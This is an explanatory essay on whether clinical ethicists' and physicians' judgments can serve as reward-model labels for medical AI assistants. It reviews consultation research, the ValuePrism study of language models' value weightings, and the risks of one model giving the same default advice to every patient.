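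Ethicists' experience varies as much as their reading, so listing a rater as an "ethicist" doesn't show how much experience they have. Researchers who sampled 600 American general hospitals estimated that ethics consultants now handle 68,000 cases a year, 94% more than in 2000, but the median hospital had only three cases a year. The share of hospitals that formally evaluated their consultation service had fallen from 28% to 19%. According to Relias Media's *Do Clinicians Follow Ethics Recommendations?*, some ethicists receive hundreds of requests a year and clinicians defer to them, while others receive very few and have trouble getting anyone to follow their advice.

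### Facilitators, advisers and mediators

Consultations vary partly because consultants disagree about what a consultation should produce. Some act as advisers, who study the case as a visiting specialist would and recommend the course of action they think best. Others act as facilitators, who help the people involved clarify facts and values, set out the permissible options, and leave the choice to whoever has the right to make it. Mediators focus on the conflict and look for an agreement that everyone can live with, within the limits of law and accepted ethics.

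Ethics consultants who give advice can argue that a doctor who asks for help with a patient wants an answer, and that a good answer improves the patient's care. Schmitz, Groß and Pauli (2021) summarise the debate in *Is there a need for a clear advice?* and report the critics' reply that nobody has explained what qualifies a consultant to name the best option in a morally complex case. A recommendation can also leave one side of a family dispute feeling that it has lost.

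The ASBH favours facilitation, but the draft third edition of its *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants* also allows recommendations. It says that the most common ones concern process, such as contacting a relative, assessing whether a patient can decide for herself or holding another family meeting. It says consultants should advise against an unethical plan and, if only one plan is justifiable, explain why the others are not. If several are acceptable, consultants should be careful about recommending one. According to the draft, the best decision fits the patient's values and the clinicians' medical judgment, within legal and institutional limits.

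The draft illustrates this with a dying patient who wants to stop life-sustaining treatment but agrees to wait because her family will not give up. The consultant may remind the family that the decision is hers, and may strengthen her position in the discussion, but should not steer her to either option. The 78-year-old and her daughter are in a similar situation. The ethicist in their case has so far made only a process recommendation, that someone should talk to the patient alone. A reward model that counted the ethicist's choice of answer B as a vote for conservative care would be inaccurate.

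Schmitz and colleagues analysed all 243 ethics consultations at the university hospital in Aachen, Germany, between 2008 and 2019. Consultants there begin with facilitation and make a recommendation if someone asks for one or if the parties settle on something unethical. They made one in 131 (55.5%) of the 236 cases with a recorded outcome, always at someone's request. They never had to step in over an unethical plan reached in a facilitated meeting.

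Physicians requested 81% of the consultations, and their requests were more likely to lead to a recommendation. Only one request came from a patient. Facilitated meetings with relatives ended in a recommendation in 10 of 59 cases, compared with 75 of 83 formal consultations. A developer who trained a reward model on recommendations from such a service would be training it mostly on answers to doctors' questions. The cases without a recommendation would be hard to interpret, because several options may have been acceptable or the participants may not have wanted advice.

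### Whether ethicists are moral experts

The argument for taking labels from ethicists depends on what they are expert in. *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation* (Gasparetto, Jox and Picozzi, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of expertise. The first is knowledge of ethical theories, guidelines, earlier cases and the relevant law, which hardly anyone disputes that trained consultants have. The second is skill in working out and justifying what should happen in a particular case, and the claim that consultants are better at this than others is more controversial. The third is practical wisdom, which is a matter of character as much as knowledge, and is the boldest claim. Gasparetto and colleagues defend the first two and think the third would need much more support.

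Sceptics doubt that ethics contains the kind of knowledge that makes someone an expert. They also point out that people hold well-justified but conflicting moral opinions, and that nobody has a privileged position from which to decide between them. When ethicists disagree, a developer has no independent way to find out whose labels are better. Further tests or the course of the disease may show which of two pathologists was right about a biopsy, but no later result will settle whether a patient should accept three months of dialysis for her daughter's sake.

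Disagreement among ethicists is a strong argument against treating one ethicist's choice as ground truth, but a much weaker one against more modest kinds of expertise. An experienced consultant will notice that a patient has twice mentioned being a burden, recognize that she may not be choosing freely, and know how to ask her about it. Consultants who have that skill can still disagree about what she should do once she has answered.

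Ethicists also disagree about whether consultants should be neutral. Gasparetto and colleagues think consultants should be fair to everyone involved and open about their arguments, but they reject neutrality about values and outcomes if it means moral indifference. They argue that someone with no view about outcomes could not object when a family tried to force dialysis on a patient who had refused it. They would also let consultants share personal opinions that are clearly labelled as personal. The first edition of the ASBH's standards (1998) allowed this, but the second (2011) warned that recommending one course where several are justified would be too authoritarian.

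The dispute is sharpest over religion. The bioethicist Janet Malek argues that a consultant's religious worldview should have no place in forming or communicating recommendations. Colgrove and Evans reply in *The Place for Religious Content in Clinical Ethics Consultations* that none of her arguments succeeds. Whoever is right, the survey figures on abortion and euthanasia suggest that a consultant's religious outlook could easily affect a judgment without anyone mentioning it.

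In *Which opinion should a clinical ethicist give*, Walter Edinger advises consultants who dissent from their profession to give the consensus view, their own view and the arguments for each. Raters could do the same, so that a developer would know whether an unusual label came from someone who didn't know the consensus or someone who knew it and disagreed.

### Agreement on cases without agreement on reasons

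The best-known evidence that moral judgments converge comes from a national commission that the US Congress set up in 1974 to recommend rules for research on human beings. Its members included scientists, lawyers and ethicists with different religious and philosophical commitments. Albert Jonsen, a commissioner, and Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who worked for the commission, reported in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988) that the commissioners largely agreed on what to recommend about particular kinds of research, such as studies with children, but gave different reasons for their votes. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that people can be more certain about cases than about the principles behind them. They defended casuistry, which means reasoning from clear cases to harder ones that resemble them.

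Their report is an account of one commission by people who took part in it. The commission had to produce recommendations, so its members had strong reasons to agree, and they could talk for months and adjust the wording until most of them could accept it. Consultants who fill in a questionnaire alone have no such pressure, which may partly explain why the 1993 survey found so much less agreement.

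Records of real consultations provide some support for Jonsen and Toulmin. Nagao, Kadooka and Asai (2014), in *Comparison of ethical judgments exhibited by clients and ethics consultants in Japan*, examined all 60 requests that a free Japanese service handled over five years, most of them from health professionals. In 25 cases the judgments could not be compared, usually because the client's opinion was unclear or the consultants did not take a position. In the other 35, client and consultants reached the same conclusion 26 times, though for different reasons in 16 of those 26 cases.

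In three cases, for example, a patient wanted treatment that the client and the consultants both opposed. The clients' reasons included the advanced stage of the disease and limits set by medical regulations. The consultants thought the risks outweighed the benefits, wanted to know why the patient was so insistent, and held that the hospital's administrative system should not take precedence over the patient's best interests.

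The client and the consultants reached the same conclusion more often when the patient could decide for herself (12 of 17 cases) than when she could not or her ability was uncertain (14 of 37). These counts include cases in which somebody withheld an opinion. The woman with kidney failure belongs to the first group. The study probably overstates how often independent judges would agree, because the consultants knew only what the client had written in the request.

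Experts also agree readily about what a good answer should mention. *PrinciplismQA* (2025), a test of medical ethics for language models, contains 1,521 open questions and 6,692 key points for marking the answers. At least two experts reviewed each item, and they disagreed about 274 key points, or 4%. But the reviewers were checking existing points, which is easier than writing their own. They could also agree that an answer should mention the patient's wishes and still disagree about how much those wishes should count.

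Agreement of this kind is useful for a reward, but it may not extend to new cases. Suppose two ethicists both mark conservative care as acceptable for the 78-year-old, one because she understands her situation and has refused dialysis, the other because dialysis would probably bring her more burden than benefit. If the patient were instead a woman of the same age with no other illness, who refused dialysis even though it could give her several good years, the first ethicist's judgment would stay the same, while the second might hesitate. A reward model trained only on their shared label would have no basis for predicting this possible disagreement. Developers who want to apply such labels to new cases also need the ethicists' reasons.

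### Whether consultations help

If ethics consultations reliably improved care, that would be indirect evidence that the consultants' judgments were good. Bell, Salis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical ethics consultations*, found 48 studies that reported outcomes. The studies differed widely in who the consultants were, what they did and what the researchers measured, and few used validated instruments. Researchers most often measured the quality of the service, such as whether people found it useful, then the process, and then clinical results.

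Clinicians often find ethics consultation useful. At one university hospital in the early 1990s, more than 90% of attending physicians thought consultations had helped clarify ethical issues and increased their confidence in decisions, though only 36% of the consultations led to significant changes in the patient's management. A more recent staff survey at an American academic hospital, *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests*, found less favorable ratings. Physicians who had used the service gave its effectiveness a median rating of 71 out of 100, and nurses gave it 61. Staff who did not want to use it again complained of variable quality, recommendations they disagreed with and a lack of specific recommendations.

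These findings can't show that a label is correct. People may be satisfied because the consultants listened well, or because they got the answer they wanted. In one small evaluation, four of six family members were very satisfied with the process, and the two who were very dissatisfied were the two who disagreed with the committee's opinion. The studies do suggest that a consultation can help without changing the decision, by making the issues clearer to the people who have to make it.

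### What ethicists' judgments can support in a reward

Ethicists are better justified in marking the range of acceptable options than in picking one option within it. Marking the range requires knowledge of law, professional standards and earlier cases, and practice in justifying judgments, all of which good consultants have. Picking between dialysis and conservative care for a particular patient also requires knowing how much she would give up to stay at home. She knows that better than the ethicist does, and under the profession's standards, consultants should not substitute their own values for hers.

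A pooled reward handles these two kinds of judgment badly. Suppose ethicists choose between two answers in the proportions that the surveys found for individual questions. With a split of 95 to 5, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the scores 2.9 points apart. With a split of 59 to 41, the gap is 0.36 points, which looks like a mild preference even though ethicists on both sides may hold firm convictions. Training can then magnify the majority. If the assistant starts out equally likely to give either answer and the drift penalty β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the majority's answer exp(0.36/0.1), or roughly 38, times as often as the other. A 59% majority among the ethicists would become about 97% of the assistant's answers.

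Developers can avoid this by asking several ethicists with different outlooks to mark each option as acceptable, unacceptable or uncertain, and to give a reason, rather than to pick the best option. Near-unanimous marks could set firm limits. Where the panel splits, its members disagree about where the limit lies, and the data should record that limit as contested rather than let a small majority rule out an option. Developers should treat even unanimous marks with some caution if the panel's members all share a background.

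Much of ethicists' advice concerns process, so they can also supply criteria for how an answer should proceed. For the 78-year-old, a panel would probably mark dialysis, a three-month trial and conservative care as acceptable, and dialysis against her will as unacceptable. It might add that the assistant should find out whether she is worried about being a burden before helping her decide. Answer B earns some credit for this because it begins with a question about what she wants. Answer A could earn the same credit by including such a question, even if it then explained how to prepare for dialysis.

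## How physicians and AI models choose when values conflict

Even when several options are acceptable for the 78-year-old, an adviser may recommend one of them. A doctor's recommendation depends partly on how the doctor weighs her wish to stay at home against the chance of living some months longer. A language model's recommendation also implies a weighting, even if nobody chose it. Researchers can estimate these weightings by giving doctors and models the same dilemmas and comparing their choices.

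*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind called ValuePrism. Earlier research found that both doctors and models often choose differently from what their stated values suggest, so the test doesn't ask about values directly, though that would be simpler.

### Fifty dilemmas with two options

Each ValuePrism case describes a patient and offers two mutually exclusive recommendations. In one case, a baby girl born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator and has severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. She could survive, possibly with severe disability. Her parents want all life-sustaining treatment to continue, while several clinicians worry that it has become disproportionate. The respondent must recommend either continuing intensive care or taking her off the ventilator and keeping her comfortable. Hospital policy and state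 law permit both, and the description rules out a time-limited trial.

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, drafted the cases from published ones. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, often because the choice depended more on clinical evidence than on values, or because it was clear who had the right to decide. Two physicians had to approve each of the remaining 50, the second without knowing what the first had decided. The physicians' grounds for rejection resemble the five-question test, so the remaining cases are good candidates for legitimate disagreement.

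Each option has four tags, which record whether it promotes, violates or is neutral towards autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. In a psychiatric emergency, for example, holding a patient involuntarily promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. In every case, each option has at least one value in its favour. Respondents did not see the tags.

Twenty-five American physicians answered each case once in an online survey. In January 2026, the researchers also gave the cases to 12 language models, ten times each, at a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers. They prompted each model to answer as an experienced physician advising a patient and to recommend one of the two options. The models replied in free text, and another model extracted the choice. A human reader checked 50 of these replies and agreed with the extracted choice every time.

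### From choices to a value profile

ValuePrism turns a set of choices into a value profile, the relative weights that the choices imply for competing values. It first converts the tags to numbers (+1 for promotes, 0 for neutral and −1 for violates), then subtracts option 2's numbers from option 1's to get the case's value-difference vector, Δ.

Suppose option 1 for the 78-year-old is to recommend conservative care and option 2 is to recommend preparing for dialysis. This example leaves out nonmaleficence and justice to keep the arithmetic short. Conservative care promotes autonomy because she has asked for it, and it can count as neutral on beneficence. Preparing for dialysis goes against her stated wish but promotes beneficence by offering her some extra time.

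| | Autonomy | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative care | +1 | 0 |
| Preparing for dialysis | −1 | +1 |
| Difference (Δ) | 2 | −1 |

The next step is a logistic regression, which relates these differences to the share of answers, p, that favour option 1:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w_A·Δ_A + w_B·Δ_B + w_N·Δ_N + w_J·Δ_J

The left side is the log-odds of choosing option 1, which is zero when p is 50%. Each w is the weight on one value. The equation has no intercept (constant term) because the researchers randomised the order of the options, so being listed first should not make an option more popular. This is another form of the Bradley–Terry formula from reward modelling, with each option's score equal to the weighted sum of its tags.

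One case cannot determine two weights, so a second is needed. A patient has not made up his mind about a drug that works better the sooner he starts. Giving him a week to decide promotes autonomy, while advising him to start today promotes beneficence and overrides no stated wish, so the differences are 1 and −1. Suppose a model recommends conservative care in 7 answers out of 10 and the week's wait in 6 out of 10. The log-odds are ln(7/3) = 0.847 and ln(6/4) = 0.405, which gives

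2w_A − w_B = 0.847
w_A − w_B = 0.405.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a weight of about 0.44 for autonomy, which leaves about 0.04 for beneficence. With 50 cases and only four weights, no solution fits every case exactly, so the regression finds the weights that make the observed answers most probable.

Finally, a function called softmax converts the weights into shares that add up to 1:

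π_v = exp(w_v / T) / Σ exp(w_u / T), with T = 0.262.

With T = 0.262, exp(0.44/T) is about 5.4 and exp(0.04/T) is about 1.15, so the profile is 82% autonomy and 18% beneficence. Chandak and colleagues chose T by simulating 500 decision-makers with known weights and finding the value that recovered those weights best.

The percentages depend heavily on T. If T were 1, the same answers would give a profile of 60% and 40%. The percentages also depend on how consistently someone chooses. A model that made the same trade-off more consistently, so that both weights doubled, would get a profile of 96% and 4%. A lopsided profile can therefore reflect consistency as well as strong priorities.

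### What the physicians and models chose

The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option had more than 70% support. Their Fleiss κ was 0.244, on a scale where 0 means the raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 means they agree perfectly.

Chandak and colleagues measured the spread of answers to each case with entropy:

H = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

This measure is 0 when all answers match and 1 when they split evenly. The physicians' median across cases was 0.855, which corresponds to a split of 18 to 7. The median was 0 for 11 of the 12 models, so each of them gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases. The models did not vary more on the cases that divided the physicians (the average correlation was −0.005).

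The physicians' median entropy measures variation among 25 people who each answered once, while the models' median entropy measures variation across repeated answers by a single model. The results show that asking one model repeatedly will not reproduce the range of opinion in a group of doctors. An assistant has distributional pluralism if its answers, over many samples, vary in the same proportions as a population's, and none of these models came close. The results do not show that models are more reliable than doctors, because a physician who saw the same case ten times might also have repeated her answer.

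The consistency was not just a result of the instruction to choose. When the researchers removed it and retested ten of the models, about 99% of answers still recommended one of the two options. In tests of three models, they also reworded the value-laden phrases in the cases. Fewer than 9% of answers then departed from a model's usual choice, compared with 3% when the text stayed the same. Reversing what a phrase meant, for instance by making the patient prefer the other treatment, raised the figure to 23%, so the models usually kept their choice even when the values changed.

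The value profiles varied much more from one model to another:

| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Distance from physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% | 0.128 |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% | 0.149 |
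| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% | 0.150 |
| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% | 0.167 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% | 0.176 |

The distance in the last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no overlap. To judge which distances were unusual, the researchers repeatedly resampled the panel and measured how far each physician was from a profile fitted to the others. Of these distances, 95% were below 0.147. Kimi K2, Sonar Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 exceeded that limit, the first two only slightly. These four gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8% of the weight, compared with 43.7% for the pooled physicians.

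The other eight models were within the physicians' range, but this is limited reassurance because the distance doesn't show the direction in which a model differs. Individual physicians gave autonomy a weight of 17% to 81%, with a median of 34%. All 12 models were below that median, and six gave autonomy less weight than any physician did. The physicians' profiles are imprecise, since each is based on 50 single answers and only 11 of the 25 differed significantly from equal weights. But imprecision alone probably doesn't explain why every model was below the median.

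A low weight on autonomy means that what the patient or family wanted had less influence on a model's recommendation in the cases that reviewers kept. This looks worrying because autonomy often takes precedence when the four principles conflict, as Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) write in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*. But reviewers had rejected many drafts in which the patient's right to decide settled the matter, so the low weight does not mean that these models would treat the 78-year-old against her will.

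### Discussing both sides and choosing one

The models' written answers were more balanced than their choices. Chandak and colleagues scored each answer on whether it mentioned the values on both sides of a case. In the psychiatric case, beneficence and nonmaleficence favour holding the patient, and autonomy and justice favour the alternative. An answer that mentions beneficence, nonmaleficence and autonomy but not justice covers all of one side and half of the other, so it scores (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The average across models and cases was 0.86. A related score for how much of the answer dealt with each side's values was lower, at 0.61.

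By this measure, the models showed Overton pluralism, meaning that an answer presents the range of reasonable positions. Another model labelled the sentences, and two reviewers each judged about 86% of the labelling justified. The measure is somewhat generous because some of the mistakes counted routine follow-up plans or clinical facts as discussions of a value.

A model can discuss both sides in every answer and still always choose the same one, because mentioning a consideration does not change how much weight it gets. Suppose a model gives the possible extra months slightly more weight than the 78-year-old's wish to be at home. It can describe both fairly in ten answers and recommend preparing for dialysis in all ten. Its recommendations would vary only if they involved enough randomness to outweigh that small difference.

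Training on a reward pooled across raters may remove much of that randomness, because the assistant can learn to nearly always give the answer that a modest majority of raters prefer. A rubric that gives points for mentioning both treatments would make the assistant discuss both more often, but its recommendation would be just as fixed. Chandak and colleagues did not study how the models were trained, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

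The patient normally sees one answer. Because it mentions her concerns, the recommendation seems to follow from them, and she can't tell from it that 7 out of 25 doctors might have advised the opposite.

### How much the profiles can show

The physicians were a convenience sample, recruited mainly through American academic medical centres, and they volunteered about an hour of their time. Other doctors, particularly in other countries, might weigh autonomy differently, so the comparison applies only to this panel.

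Forcing a choice between two options makes the answers comparable, but it excludes much of what good advisers do. Respondents could not choose the three-month trial the daughter requested or the ethicist's proposal to talk to the patient alone. ValuePrism measures which way a doctor or model leans without those alternatives. A doctor who would nearly always ask another question first still gets a profile, but it omits that habit, which is the most important thing about how she works.

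Some values don't fit the four principles. Antiel, Humeniuk and Tilburt (2014), in *Spanning our differences*, surveyed 1,032 American physicians about their moral intuitions. Physicians who strongly objected to helping a terminally ill patient hasten her death and those who had no objection differed most on sanctity, by 1.2 points on a six-point scale. Antiel and colleagues argue that principlism largely leaves out sanctity, loyalty and respect for authority. If a physician in the ValuePrism panel recommended life support because she considers life sacred, the regression would have to attribute her choice to beneficence or another of the four principles.

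The tags are a bigger problem. Eight physicians who had helped build the benchmark retagged all the cases without seeing the original tags, and pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time. They usually disagreed about whether an option affected a value at all, and much less often about the direction of the effect. Chandak and colleagues then refitted the profiles, changing a tag only if most of its annotators chose a different one. This changed 38 of the 400 tags, but only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top value, and 2 kept the same order of all four.

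In the worked example, an annotator might mark preparing for dialysis as neutral on autonomy because the patient can still refuse it later. The autonomy difference then falls from 2 to 1, so both cases have the same differences and the regression fits a single probability to them, 13 out of 20. The model's profile moves from 82% autonomy to 91% even though its answers have not changed.

Comparisons with the physicians held up better. The order of the models by distance from the panel stayed largely the same after the new tagging, with Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large closest and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro furthest away. However, a different statistical model put eight AI models, rather than four, outside the physicians' range, each with a probability of at least 88%. There is therefore fairly good evidence that GPT-5.2 is further from these physicians than Gemini 3 Pro is, but weaker evidence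 that GPT-5.2 puts beneficence first. GPT-5.2 also drafted the cases and their initial tags, which may have affected its result in ways that are hard to predict, although physicians edited nearly half of the final cases.

Results can vary greatly with the choice of dilemmas. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models 208 dilemmas about rare diseases, many about scarce money or trial places. Every model favoured justice, choosing the option that represented it in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was at stake. Claude Sonnet 4 did so about 69% of the time, whereas justice made up only 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.5's profile in ValuePrism. The models and measures differ, but those differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

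The choices in the rare-disease cases also varied with who was making the decision. GPT models' odds of choosing the autonomy option were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. Zhao and colleagues call this an authority bias, but it may be partly appropriate, because committees have to consider other patients. Cases with different decision-makers also involved different kinds of dispute, so it is uncertain how much of the difference was due to the decision-maker alone. Whatever the cause, a single profile does not reliably predict what a model would advise in a dispute unlike those in the test.

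### Agreement between models and within them

Two other studies help show how far the consistency in ValuePrism extends. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 dilemmas with yes-or-no questions. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) asked six models about four ordinary hospital decisions, such as whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer.

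| Study | Cases | Models and repeats | Agreement between models | Same model asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandak and colleagues | 50 detailed dilemmas | 12 models, 10 times | 60–92%, depending on the pair | At least 9 of 10 answers matched in 82% of cases (median model) |
| Mitsuyama and colleagues | 60 short dilemmas | 5 models, 3 times | 79% on average (κ 0.55) | All answers matched in 85–100% of cases |
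| Landon and colleagues | 4 hospital decisions | 6 models, 5 times | Splits of 3–3, 3–3, 4–2 and 5–1 | All answers matched in 12 of 24 model–case pairs |

The 60-dilemma audit by Mitsuyama and colleagues found moderate agreement between models, and each model's answers were highly stable. This stability is weaker evidence than ValuePrism's because the audit used a setting that suppresses randomness. All five models answered 59 of the cases, and they gave differing answers in 27 of those. In 13 of the 27, only Llama-3-8B differed, a much smaller model that answered yes far less often than the rest. The other four models all agreed in 45 of the 59 cases.

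Models that gave the same answer sometimes gave different reasons. Mitsuyama and colleagues compared the explanations for seven cases in which all five models answered no, and the main justifications differed materially in two. The audit did not include physicians for comparison, and its scenarios, with a median length of 18 words, omit most of what an ethics consultant would want to know.

The hospital decisions produced much less stable answers. In 6 of the 24 combinations of model and case, the model split three to two over five attempts, the most inconsistent split possible. The cause could be the models, which dated from spring 2025, or the cases. Landon and colleagues wrote brief prompts like those of a busy doctor, about decisions with limited evidence, and left out the patient's values. ValuePrism cases, by contrast, include the relevant facts and wishes. A model given less information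 may favor neither option strongly, so that small random differences change its answer.

The exception was OpenEvidence, the only specialist medical product among the six, which gave the same recommendation all five times in every case, usually briefly and confidently. None of the six models pointed out that the cases were inherently uncertain. A doctor who used only OpenEvidence would have had no hint that half the models gave the opposite advice about the blood thinner.

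Older models already agreed with each other more than physicians did. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* (Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues, 2024), three models wrote and answered 1,248 multiple-choice ethics questions, and 12 physicians answered a sample. The models agreed with each other 76.8% of the time and the physicians 55.9%. Soffer and colleagues suggest that this agreement could make the models useful as consultants. But models can agree because they were trained on similar text rather than because they are right, and physicians may have legitimate reasons to disagree.

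ValuePrism also found more agreement among models than among physicians, whose pairwise agreement ranged from 38% to 82%. This is partly because each model's choice was the majority of ten answers, which removes noise, while each physician answered once. Chandak and colleagues found no significant difference in how diverse the two groups' value profiles were, and so no evidence that the models had converged on one set of values. However, the recommendations matter more to patients than the value profiles behind them.

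### Physicians' own values and what patients hear

Doctors' personal values can affect which options patients hear about. *Associations of Physician Perspectives, Personal Choices, and Counseling* (Woo, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2016–2018 survey of 135 heart specialists at four American children's hospitals. The survey asked how they counselled parents whose fetus had a severe heart defect, and what they would consider if the pregnancy were their own or their partner's. Of those who would consider termination themselves, 99% were likely to counsel parents about it, compared with 67% of those who would not.

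Their views about how well children with these defects do were not associated with counselling, which suggests that the difference came more from values than from beliefs about outcomes. For hospice care after birth, there was no clear link between what they would consider themselves and what they would raise. Of those who would consider it, 69% were likely to raise it, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance in a survey of this size.

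Woo and colleagues classified physicians as likely to counsel about termination if they disagreed that their religion, spirituality or morality kept them from supporting such counselling. That question is itself about moral objections, so some association with physicians' personal choices was almost guaranteed, which weakens the result. Nobody observed the consultations, but most physicians who would rule out an option for themselves said they still expected to discuss it, in line with professional standards.

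Doctors also choose differently for themselves than for their patients. In *How do intensive care physicians wish to die?*, a survey of 296 specialists, 73.3% said they would refuse machine support such as dialysis if they had an incurable terminal illness. That situation differs from kidney failure at 78, and fewer than a third of those invited replied. *Physicians' views and knowledge on the antibiotic treatment of pneumonia* cites earlier work in which physicians chose palliative care for themselves more often than for patients. The paper suggests that social norms, the workplace and patients' families influence what physicians recommend. The 78-year-old's nephrologist might therefore refuse dialysis in her place and still advise her to prepare for it.

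A reward model fitted to his choices would learn the advice he gives, including the effects of those pressures, but not his view of a good life with kidney failure, let alone his patient's.

### One consistent model and many different doctors

Suppose 18 of 25 doctors would recommend preparing for dialysis in a case like hers, and 7 would recommend conservative care. If patients saw doctors at random, 28% would be recommended conservative care. Two independent opinions would differ about 40% of the time (2 × 0.72 × 0.28), and the patient would learn from the disagreement that the choice depends on values. A model that always sides with the majority recommends preparation to everyone and gives the same answer when asked again. It may weigh values no more unusually than one opinionated doctor does, but it can advise millions of patients, while a doctor sees a few thousand.

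A new model version can change the advice for all users at once. When Chandak and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases. The weight on autonomy had roughly doubled to 12%, and the model was now just inside the physicians' range. Views within a profession usually change more slowly, and users would have had little reason to notice the model's change.

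Variation among doctors is not good in itself. If the 78-year-old gets conservative care only because she happened to see one of the seven, her treatment depends on luck. Chandak and colleagues cite research finding that physicians' beliefs about treatment predicted regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences did. A model that followed each patient's values would be better than leaving treatment to chance, but whether models can be steered that way is a separate question. The concern here is a model that applies one default weighting to everybody.

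Philosophers and computer scientists discuss this problem as algorithmic monoculture, in which one algorithm makes all decisions of a certain kind. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think critics have exaggerated the danger. In their main example, hiring, candidates rejected by some firms can still find work even if every firm uses the same algorithm, because firms with jobs left to fill will hire the next candidates on the list. If the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm doesn't change how many people are left without one.

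That reply works less well for medical advice. Recommending conservative care to one patient does not take a place from another, so nothing forces a model to recommend it to anyone. Every patient whose values differ from the model's could get advice that suits her badly. Unlike a job applicant, she may be able to reject the advice, but only if she knows there is a reasonable alternative.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously another objection, that a single algorithm loses information. Several algorithms can correct each other's errors, and they try options that one algorithm would neglect. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) likewise cites earlier theoretical work in which a shared scoring rule produced correlated failures and could leave society worse off than noisy, independent evaluators would. In kidney care, much of the evidence on conservative treatment comes from hospitals where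 many patients chose it. If one assistant steered nearly all patients towards dialysis, researchers would have fewer cases from which to learn how conservative treatment works out.

Hedden and Raghavan point out that combining several models could recover some of this information, though they doubt that this is always practical. Chandak and colleagues suggest showing doctors advice from several models with different profiles, but somebody would still have to choose the models and decide how much weight to give each one. Chandak and colleagues also found that the models as a group gave autonomy less weight than the median physician did, and averaging would not remove a tendency that all the models share.

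One advantage of a single model is that its errors are easier to find and correct. Hedden and Raghavan make this point about discrimination in hiring, and it applies to value weightings too. A developer can test how one model weighs time at home against a longer life across hundreds of cases and then retrain it, which nobody could do with every nephrologist. But the developer first has to decide whose weighting the model should follow.

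## Deciding whose values govern which part of the advice

Medicine divides decisions among several parties instead of letting one person's values govern everything. When the 78-year-old sees her nephrologist, he interprets her blood tests, professional bodies limit what he may reasonably offer, and she decides whether to accept what he offers. Developers could build a similar division into an assistant, so that how it weights different people's values depends on which part of the advice it is giving. They would first need to know where medicine draws these lines and which of them people still dispute.

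### Four models of the doctor's role

*Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) describes four ideals for how a doctor works with a patient. They differ mainly in what the doctor assumes about the patient's values, and an assistant would treat the 78-year-old differently under each.

| Model | Assumption about her values | What an assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
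| Paternalistic | Doctor and patient share them, so the doctor can tell what is best | Select facts that favour preparing for dialysis and encourage her to agree |
| Informative | She knows them and lacks only facts | Describe survival, time in hospital and burdens for each option, and recommend nothing |
| Interpretive | They are unclear or in conflict | Ask what she wants from the time she has, put her answer into words, check it with her and say which option fits |
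| Deliberative | She may revise them through discussion | Do all of that, then try to persuade her that some values deserve more weight, such as extra months with her daughter |

Answer A, which encourages her to prepare for dialysis, is close to the paternalistic model, and answer B is close to the interpretive one.

Few people defend paternalism outside emergencies. *Involvement of ICU families in decisions* reports that paternalism lost support when researchers found that doctors within small areas treated similar patients differently, partly because of their own cultural and religious values. The informative model keeps doctors' values out, but Emanuel and Emanuel object that people are often unsure what they want. People can also reflect on their desires and change them, and a list of facts doesn't help them do that. An interpretive doctor does, but one who is short of time may present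 his own values as the patient's.

Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model. They argue that autonomy includes examining one's own values, that people already expect doctors to urge smokers to quit, and that patients choose doctors partly for their values. They also present the objections that doctors have no special knowledge of how health should rank against other goods, and that a patient's treatment could depend on which doctor she sees.

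The argument for the deliberative model is weaker for an assistant. Emanuel and Emanuel have in mind a doctor who knows the patient, and a patient who can find another doctor if she dislikes his values. An assistant often knows only what she has typed, and she can't see its value profile, which researchers needed 50 dilemmas to estimate. Emanuel and Emanuel accept the informative model for a single visit to a walk-in centre, and the interpretive model for a patient whose values are clear but conflict. Many conversations with an assistant resemble one of these situations, so the interpretive model seems the best default, with the informative model for people who don't want to discuss their values.

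### GPT-4 in the four roles

Developers could let patients choose which model of the doctor-patient relationship an assistant follows, instead of setting a default. Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025) explored this with GPT-4 in *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, using Emanuel and Emanuel's example of a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer who has recently divorced and gone back to work. For each relationship model, they gave GPT-4 the case and the model's original description, and told it to write a conversation between the woman and a doctor.

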